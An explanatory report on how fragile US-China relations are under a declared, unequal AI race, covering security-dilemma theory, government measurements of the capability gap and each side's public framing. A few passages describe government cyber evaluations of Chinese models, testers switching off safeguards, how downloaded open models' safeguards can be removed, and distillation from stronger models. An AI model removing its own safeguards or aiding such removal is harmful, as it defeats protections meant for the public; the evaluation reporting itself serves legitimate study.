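# How fragile are US-China relations under a long, declared and unequal AI race?

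## What is the AI race, and what would make relations fragile?

The AI race usually refers to the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to get the most economic, military and diplomatic use out of it. Companies in these two countries build nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The two countries also have nuclear weapons, trade heavily with each other and disagree about Taiwan, so scholars of war have taken an interest in the race.

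Much of the talk in Washington is about who will first reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the RAND research institute think this picture is too narrow. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their July 2025 essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, count at least five races:

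1. The race to innovate, with AGI as the prize. They gave American companies a narrow lead, with China's best models only months behind.
2. The race to bring AI into armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon buys slowly, while China's policy of civil-military fusion helps to turn commercial technology into military capability fast.
3. The race to put AI to work across the economy. American firms excel in software. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs some factories around the clock without human workers.
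4. The race to supply the chips, data centers and technical standards on which other countries build. China offers cheap, "good enough" systems to poorer countries that American investors tend to pass over.
5. The race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety. This is the one they want both countries to avoid.

The risk of war depends more on whether the US and Chinese governments believe they are in an AI race, and act accordingly, than on the economics of AI. Some writers, including Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the word "race" altogether, and they may well be right about the economics.

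### Chips, compute and models

All of this depends on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. To train a model, companies link thousands of chips in a data center, feed text, code and images through them, and adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the data well. A company with more chips can train a larger model, or train one for longer. Running the finished model also takes compute, because every customer request requires new calculations. A country short of chips could own an excellent model and still struggle to offer it to many people.

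However, chips only partly determine how good models are, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese officials and companies as more focused on efficiency and adoption than on competing on scale.

Chips are also the part of the AI business that a government can most easily control, because advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make, while anyone who obtains a model's file can copy it. Compute governance is the idea that a government can control AI by restricting the hardware. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names it as one of the two main sources of today's American export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a license for it.

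### Sustained, declared, asymmetric

The race is sustained, meaning that it goes on for years with no agreed end. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, and there is no reason to expect either government to stop in 2030. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) contrasts the race with building a nuclear weapon or landing on the moon, which had clear endpoints. AGI is not a clear endpoint, because it has no agreed definition. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and the editors left each author to define the term. If a handful of specialists can't settle on one definition, two rival governments are unlikely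 to agree that one of them has won. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the benefits would arrive over many years rather than all at once, and would be reduced by losses from AI accidents, so a slower country that handled accidents better might overtake the one that got there first.

The race is also declared, meaning that at least one side announces it in public. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes an order that President Donald Trump signed early in his second term to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." A capability gap is the distance between the best AI systems of two countries, measured in test scores, months of delay or available compute. A declared gap is one that a government or company announces, whether or not it is real.

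Finally, the race is asymmetric, because one side is ahead overall and the two have different strengths. In January 2026, Foreign Affairs put American companies' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at around ten percent. China, however, leads in factory robots.

### The security dilemma

Countries can compete over an industry for decades without coming near a war. AI might be different because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The standard treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. It observes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but that states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy that could keep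 its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also block Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever British ministers intended. Two governments that are both content with the world as it is may still arm against each other, because neither can be sure what the other wants, or what its next leader will want.

How severe the dilemma becomes depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage, which for Jervis means whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those it would use to attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

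| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma, but both sides can be fairly secure at once. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, though aggression remains possible. A build-up of offensive arms gives warning. | Doubly stable |

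Jervis then divides the question of advantage into two parts. How much must a state spend to offset a rival's spending? And with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first?

Whether an arms race escalates depends on how much it costs each side to offset the other's new arms. Suppose, following Jervis's reasoning but with invented figures, that each of two rival states can offset a dollar of the other's new arms with 50 cents of its own. If one adds $100 million, the other adds $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking until the total levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the additions grow without limit, from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and so on. Race stability means that neither side gains much by building faster.

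Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. It can exist even during an arms race. Britain and Germany competed in warships before 1914, yet when war broke out each navy prepared to defend itself, because submarines, mines and coastal guns ruled out a quick attack on the enemy's harbors. On land, however, commanders on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and win quickly. They acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

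Crisis stability discourages preemptive attack, which means striking first because one believes an attack is imminent. Preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it can come when there is no crisis. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Austria and Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war largely because their leaders thought their position would weaken if they waited. Sabotaging a rival's half-built data center would be preventive, while disabling its command networks because its missiles seem about to launch would be preemptive. A long race with a declared leader mainly strengthens the motive for preventive attack, because a trailing country that believes the declaration may expect its position to keep getting worse.

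### Where AI falls in Jervis's scheme

AI is among the worst technologies for telling attack from defense. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, point out that its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to dig into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. The same data center might train a model to repair flaws in a bank's software one month and to exploit flaws in an enemy's the next. Some uses are still easy to classify, such as a missile's guidance software. Jervis quotes a British foreign secretary of the 1930s who made the general point that a blurred border still leaves plenty of ground clearly on either side. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to agree on watermarks or separate hardware that would make more military systems recognizable.

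Whether AI favors attack or defense is much less settled, and there probably isn't a single answer. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, doubts that AGI would let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or build a perfect defense against them. If he is right, Jervis's 1978 account of nuclear deterrence still holds. No country can defend against the weapons, but the attacker would be destroyed too, so the effect is the same as if defense had the advantage. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons far easier to carry out, which would favor attack. So AI belongs in the top row of the table, but which column it belongs in is disputed. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that the true answer may matter less than what leaders believe. A government that fears a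 disarming strike might act first even if such a strike is technically impossible.

An unequal race could reassure the leading country while frightening its rival. Jervis argues that a state with a wide margin of safety can wait and see, because even a nasty surprise won't ruin it. Opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb similarly reasoned that the United States was safe enough that a Soviet lead in that one weapon would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. By the opponents' reasoning, a comfortable lead in AI should make Washington more relaxed. But a state that is safe because it is stronger than all the others is also well placed to exploit them, and Jervis expects them to grow apprehensive and arm.

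### Spirals and appeasement

In a 1976 book, Jervis compared two views of what a government should do about a rival it distrusts. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes both.

In the spiral model, one government punishes another and expects better behavior, but the other becomes frightened or angry and grows more hostile. The first concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until two states with minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, one government makes a concession and expects goodwill, but its rival thinks the concession came from fear and demands another. When the first government finally sets a limit, the rival doesn't take it seriously and crosses it. The spiral model therefore implies a policy of conciliation, while the deterrence model implies firmness.

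The spiral and deterrence models both fit the dispute over chips fairly well. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* gives essentially a spiral account, in which American controls and Chinese responses build on each other until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. A proponent of the deterrence model would reply that Beijing would treat any relaxation of the controls as a sign that its own pressure works.

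Of the conditions MIT OpenCourseWare lists for choosing between the models, some support firmness toward China and others support concessions. Concessions are more dangerous when the other state is strong and when what is conceded adds to its power. China is strong, and chips add to its power. But firmness is more dangerous when the other state regards its own demands as legitimate, and the Chinese government presumably regards its demand for advanced computers that way. History doesn't settle the choice either. As Jervis notes, governments have stumbled into war both by overestimating a rival's hostility and by underestimating it. When Britain conciliated Hitler in the 1930s, it was partly trying to avoid the mistakes of 1914.

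Spirals are more likely when a state that is sure of its own peaceful purposes treats a rival's alarm as proof of guilt, and a declared race seems especially prone to this error. Jervis illustrates it with Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." An American official who regards the lead in AI as purely protective could easily hear Chinese objections the same way.

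### What would count as evidence of fragility

Relations are fragile when a modest shock, such as an incident, a new trade rule or a change of leader, could set off a serious crisis. Relations can be calm and still be fragile, so friendly summits are weak evidence of stability. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the two men hugged, and Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Taken literally, his remark means that stability depends on both men staying in office. Agreements that expire within weeks, or that only the two leaders can renew, suggest fragility even when the leaders are friendly.

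The best evidence of how fragile relations are is how the two governments respond when something goes wrong. If one answers a minor rule with a major penalty, and the other retaliates with a larger one, the relationship is behaving like the arms race in which each dollar of spending prompts $1.50 in response. If officials respond in proportion and keep meeting as planned, it is sturdier than the rhetoric suggests. The Shenzhen meeting is slightly encouraging by that standard, because it went ahead despite new friction over AI chips and the resignation of the head of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. But both leaders badly wanted to meet, so it was an easy test.

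Jervis suspected that harmonious relations between states owe more to regular, tightly constrained dealings than to accurate understanding of each other. Six days before the summit, trade officials from the two countries held the first session of a new Board of Trade by video conference. If Jervis was right, that meeting may deserve more weight than the hug. But the board deals with trade, and a habit of cooperation over tariffs and farm goods might not carry over to a dispute about a cyberattack or a frontier model.

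Fragility also depends on how long each government thinks it can safely wait. Leaders who expect the next six months to decide the whole race may feel they have no time to check an ambiguous report before acting on it, while those who believe they could fall six months behind without disaster have that time.

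## How far ahead is the United States, and how well can anyone tell?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months on the more careful measurements. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months, although some widely read leaderboards show the two countries almost level.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model's lag is roughly the time since an American model first reached the same score. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Every top-scoring model in that period was American.

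The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. In its newest evaluation of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, CAISI (2026) put the company's V4 Pro model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI uses a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so only the difference between the two matters. On the published scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the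 time.

Two months later the lag looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same result on cyber skills with its own tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence, because it has few of them and because a model that gets stuck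 may lack persistence rather than hacking skill. It also warns against applying the results outside cyber.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked each model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The American models gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, in about 20 cases, while K3 did not in any. But K3 finished the whole network attack in one run out of ten, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a model can be well behind and still be dangerous. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the results are preliminary.

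### Open against closed, China against America

AISI compared open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. People often treat the two comparisons as the same because the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American. But Alibaba, a Chinese company, also sells closed models, and Google releases some open ones.

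Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; an earlier estimate put them only three months behind. The four-month figure doesn't show that China's average lag of seven months has nearly halved, because the two figures compare different groups of models and the seven-month one covers a longer period. That period includes the year or so after March 2023 when, as Epoch AI notes, GPT-4 stayed on top of the index. The gap between open and closed models does sometimes coincide with the gap between China and the United States. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so China's strongest open model was probably also its strongest model.

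The same gap in scores can give two different lags. Epoch's researchers put the open models' lag at four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The lags differ because top scores rise in jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025, so K2.6 counts as five months behind, even though its score was slightly closer to that of GPT-5, released in August.

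### How much capability is eight months?

Suppose the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A country eight months behind is then two doublings behind, so its models can handle tasks only a quarter as long as its rival's can. If its best model can complete a task that takes a programmer four hours, its rival's can complete one that takes 16. In general, the ratio between the two task lengths is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

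This assumes that the doubling is steady, that the trailing country is following the same curve eight months behind, and that a lag measured on one set of tests also holds for long tasks. The doubling time matters as much as the lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and at that rate an eight-month lag is only a factor of two. Tasks four times as long also aren't necessarily worth four times as much. The difference in length may matter little when a person can split a job into short pieces, but a great deal when an attack works only if its last step is completed.

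When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and puts the recent rate at 14 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points, compared with about four at the earlier rate. China could therefore have stayed the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. If American progress slowed, the capability gap would shrink even if the lag in months stayed the same.

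### Chips, power, people and factories

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's resources for an ability to build frontier models. In the table below, the entries on chips, researchers and electricity come from Qian. Those on investment, models, patents, papers and robots come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The compute shares are the Foreign Affairs estimate from January, and the first and last rows draw on the US government tests.

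| Dimension | Leader | Size of gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-round model capability | United States | 6 to 8 months | May to July 2026 |
| Compute | United States | About 70% of the world total against 10% | January 2026 |
| Supply of advanced chips and memory | United States | Large, but without an agreed figure | 2026 |
| Private investment in AI | United States | $285.9 billion, more than 20 times China's disclosed total | 2025 |
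| Notable new models | United States | 50 against 30 | 2025 |
| Top researchers | United States | Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one | 2025 |
| Electricity generation | China | About twice the US total | 2026 |
| Industrial robot installations | China | China leads in new installations | 2026 report |
| AI patents granted | China | 74% of the world total against 12% | 2024 |
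| AI research papers | China | 17.8% of the world total against 7.6% | 2024 |
| Price for similar capability | China | V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest US rival on 5 of 7 tests | May 2026 |

Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the real limit on China. Cheap electricity can partly make up for worse chips, because a company can afford to run less efficient ones, but it can't replace chips the company doesn't have. Industry also uses nearly two thirds of China's electricity. The American lead in chips is mainly in design. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, which is one reason the island matters so much to both governments.

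The gap in compute can be much larger than the gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, though its figures for both models are speculative. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the index. The extra chips may matter more for research. Qian notes that researchers at Chinese companies have less room to try new ideas because compute is short, and that they earn roughly an eighth of what American labs offer.

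Some of China's leads are weaker than they look. China has most of the AI patents, but the United States leads in high-impact ones and still had 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, compared with China's 41. The American lead in investment is probably exaggerated too, because the Chinese total leaves out much of the money that comes through the state.

China may also have a deeper field of AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which could produce the next surprise.

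Adoption is harder to judge, because Chinese models are spreading even inside the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, July 2026) reported that price is a large part of the appeal. On cyber tasks that both models reliably solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The research firm Gartner forecasts that the share of the world's corporations using Chinese models will rise from 5 percent in 2025 to 50 percent by 2027, according to *China’s AI models narrowing performance gap, highlighted by cost efficiency* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that forecast.

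### Why the estimates are uncertain

Many tests have become too easy. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave five models three sets of high-school competition mathematics, and every score fell between 95 and 100 percent, so the results couldn't show whether one model was far better at mathematics than the others. On CAISI's private programming test, in which models translate working software from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. An average across benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how many easy ones it includes.

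Companies also choose which results to publish. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had fixed in advance. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 also topped a well-known coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week later, the British and American testers published its score of zero out of 41. These gaps can arise without cheating, because developers improve what they measure and public test questions can end up in training data. Private tests avoid that last problem, but outsiders can't check them.

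A company that is behind can also narrow the gap cheaply through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves money because much of the cost of building a good model lies in finding out what good answers look like, and the stronger model's developer has already paid for that. Distillation is a poor way to overtake, though, because the copier needs a better model to copy.

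A distilled model may also look stronger than it is, since it tends to do best on the kinds of question its developer thought to ask. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests this may be why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, while several Chinese companies deny relying on the practice. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for how a fairly small Chinese model came to rival the leading American ones, which is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at building models and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. Both explanations could be partly right, and only the companies know how much each one accounts for.

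Tests also miss models that nobody outside a company can use. Epoch AI's table, for instance, lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and without a score. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true gap is larger than the measured one. For an ordinary hacker, though, the gap may be smaller than measured. The government testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads an open Chinese model can remove its safeguards.

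China's compute is hard to count because some of it is abroad. Data centers elsewhere in Asia have long rented advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. After Washington tightened its rules in late 2026, data centers in the region had spare capacity, which suggests the rentals had been substantial.

Finally, the American tester is not neutral. When the office published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary declared in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates." In an August 2026 letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had removed two of the office's leaders and that others had blocked the office from publishing some of its assessments. It is reassuring that the British government found nearly the same lag on cyber tasks.

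### Wider or narrower since 2024?

Measured in months, the gap has shown no clear trend since early 2025. The 14-month maximum probably dates from the long period when GPT-4 led, so the gap did shrink at first. Since then, each new release has widened or narrowed it. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by September as newer American models overtook it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile."

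Estimates from the autumn of 2026 were even more confusing. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, down from 15 percent early in the year, based on a benchmark on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Later that month, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only three points behind the American leader on the Artificial Analysis index (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By late November the same model was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase is real. The lag could reach nine months if American companies block distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

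Informed people disagree even about the same model. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed the United States pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the gap was holding steady on the Artificial Analysis index. A company that wants cheap code might reasonably see near parity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. An official worried about cyberattacks will look at the hardest tasks, where the American lead is large. Because progress has sped up, that lead has probably grown when measured in capability, even though it hasn't grown when measured in months.

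The disagreement is partly about data and partly about how large a lead is enough. On a trip to Washington, Qian put that second question to people who wanted a bigger lead, and none of them had a clear answer.

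## Who has declared a race, and does China accept the description?

The US government has declared an AI race with China in writing, and the president often repeats it. The Chinese government treats AI as a field of international competition in plans for its own officials, but in diplomacy it mostly avoids the word "race" and talks about shared risks.

### What Washington has declared

The main American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In his speech launching it on July 23, 2025, Trump said he was there "to declare that America is going to win" the race. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who advised him on science, AI and national security, signed the introduction. They describe a race for "global dominance" that the country must win as it won the space race.

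The plan is less clear about what winning means. In the introduction, the winner is the country with the largest "AI ecosystem," because it will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A few pages later, America must have the most powerful systems and also lead in using them. The plan then identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption by large organizations, such as those in health care, rather than a shortage of good models. Much of the work it would give officials involves building permits and getting hospitals to try new software.

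Little of that should worry Beijing, but other parts of the plan might. It tells intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and to compare how fast rival militaries adopt AI. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. On the opening page, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which a country in second place would probably find hard to accept. The government's online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* also declares a capability gap by claiming that the United States leads the world in data center construction, computing hardware and models.

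In July 2026 Trump said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win," as Asia Times (2026) reported. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," in remarks covered by CBS News and the Associated Press.

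Trump's tone softened slightly in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS in an interview that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed that China had no guardrails, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported. That claim is wrong. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and to register their algorithms, with a heavy emphasis on political content. About ten days after the interview, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

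Trump put the lead he wants to protect at "a lot" in August, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China* reported. In the CBS interview he put it at about a year, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). That is longer than the six to eight months that the more careful tests suggest. Yet other officials in his administration were considering a ban on Chinese models and warning that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. Both claims support continuing the race, whether to protect a large lead or to widen a small one, so it is hard to think of a measurement that would lead Washington to call it off.

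### The executives' case for a democratic lead

AI executives had made a more careful argument before the Action Plan. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to it. The coalition would then use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. He hoped that adversaries would eventually find it better to accept this bargain than to keep competing.

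In January 2025, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China could obtain millions of advanced chips, both countries would have extremely capable AI within a few years, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. Their lead might become permanent, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

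The argument holds only if AI brings decisive military power, chips are the main constraint, and a democratic government is safer with that power than an authoritarian one. It also assumes that China would put up with being shut out for long enough, and this assumption bears most directly on war.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the choice more bluntly in the Washington Post in July 2024, writing that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. OpenAI applied this view to policy in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. The warning served OpenAI's commercial interests, since copyright law is an expensive problem for the company regardless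 of Chinese competition, but it may still have been sincere.

Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it to support restricting chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win, and complained about regulation and energy costs in the West. He soon said instead that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should win over the world's developers, which for Nvidia means selling chips to as many of them as possible.

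### What Beijing tells its own officials

China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, eight years before the American plan. It is a competitive document. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and told officials to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. It set three deadlines:

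1. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries.
2. By 2025, some of its technologies and applications were to lead the world, after major breakthroughs in basic theory.
3. By 2030, it was to be the world's main center of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time.

An American reader could fairly call the State Council's goal a declaration of a race. But Chinese plans often aim for first place in a civilian industry by a certain date, and the State Council did not say that whoever came second would be at the winner's mercy.

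In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council wants AI to spread through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it isn't obvious how anyone would measure that. It also wants China to have an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The policy contains no deadline for AGI and no target for beating the United States.

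### What Beijing says abroad

On July 26, 2025, three days after Trump launched his plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered to host the organization in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. In July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in a further appeal in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

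China's proposal for a cooperation body can also serve its competitive interests, because Chinese companies do better in poorer countries if China helps write the standards there. The American plan had already listed Chinese influence in such bodies as something to resist, so each government can see the other's international program as part of the contest.

At the Shenzhen summit in November, Xi continued to describe AI as a shared risk. He asked for closer coordination against its safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, Global Times (2026) reported. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi did not respond by promising that China would win an AI race.

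*Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) concludes that Beijing appears to be presenting unregulated AI as a common threat instead of a race. That seems right as a description of Chinese diplomacy, but it is weaker as evidence of Chinese intentions, because a country that is behind has good reason to recommend rules that would slow the leader. Chinese officials may also believe what they say about the risks, but their public statements would probably look much the same if they didn't.

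The US and Chinese governments have not agreed on a name for their talks on AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which stops short of adopting it. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the November meeting, as described by EconoTimes, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi talks about AI.

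The American name seems to be mostly a matter of taste. Arab 48 reported that Trump told CBS "super" does the technology more justice than "artificial." But specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a reader of only the American text might think China had agreed to negotiate about AI that capable.

### Is Beijing racing toward AGI?

Trump told CBS that Xi is very interested in "super intelligence" and that China would have it if America did not. He was describing private conversations in words that the Chinese side does not use. Public evidence is a better guide to whether China accepts that it is in a race, but it is mixed.

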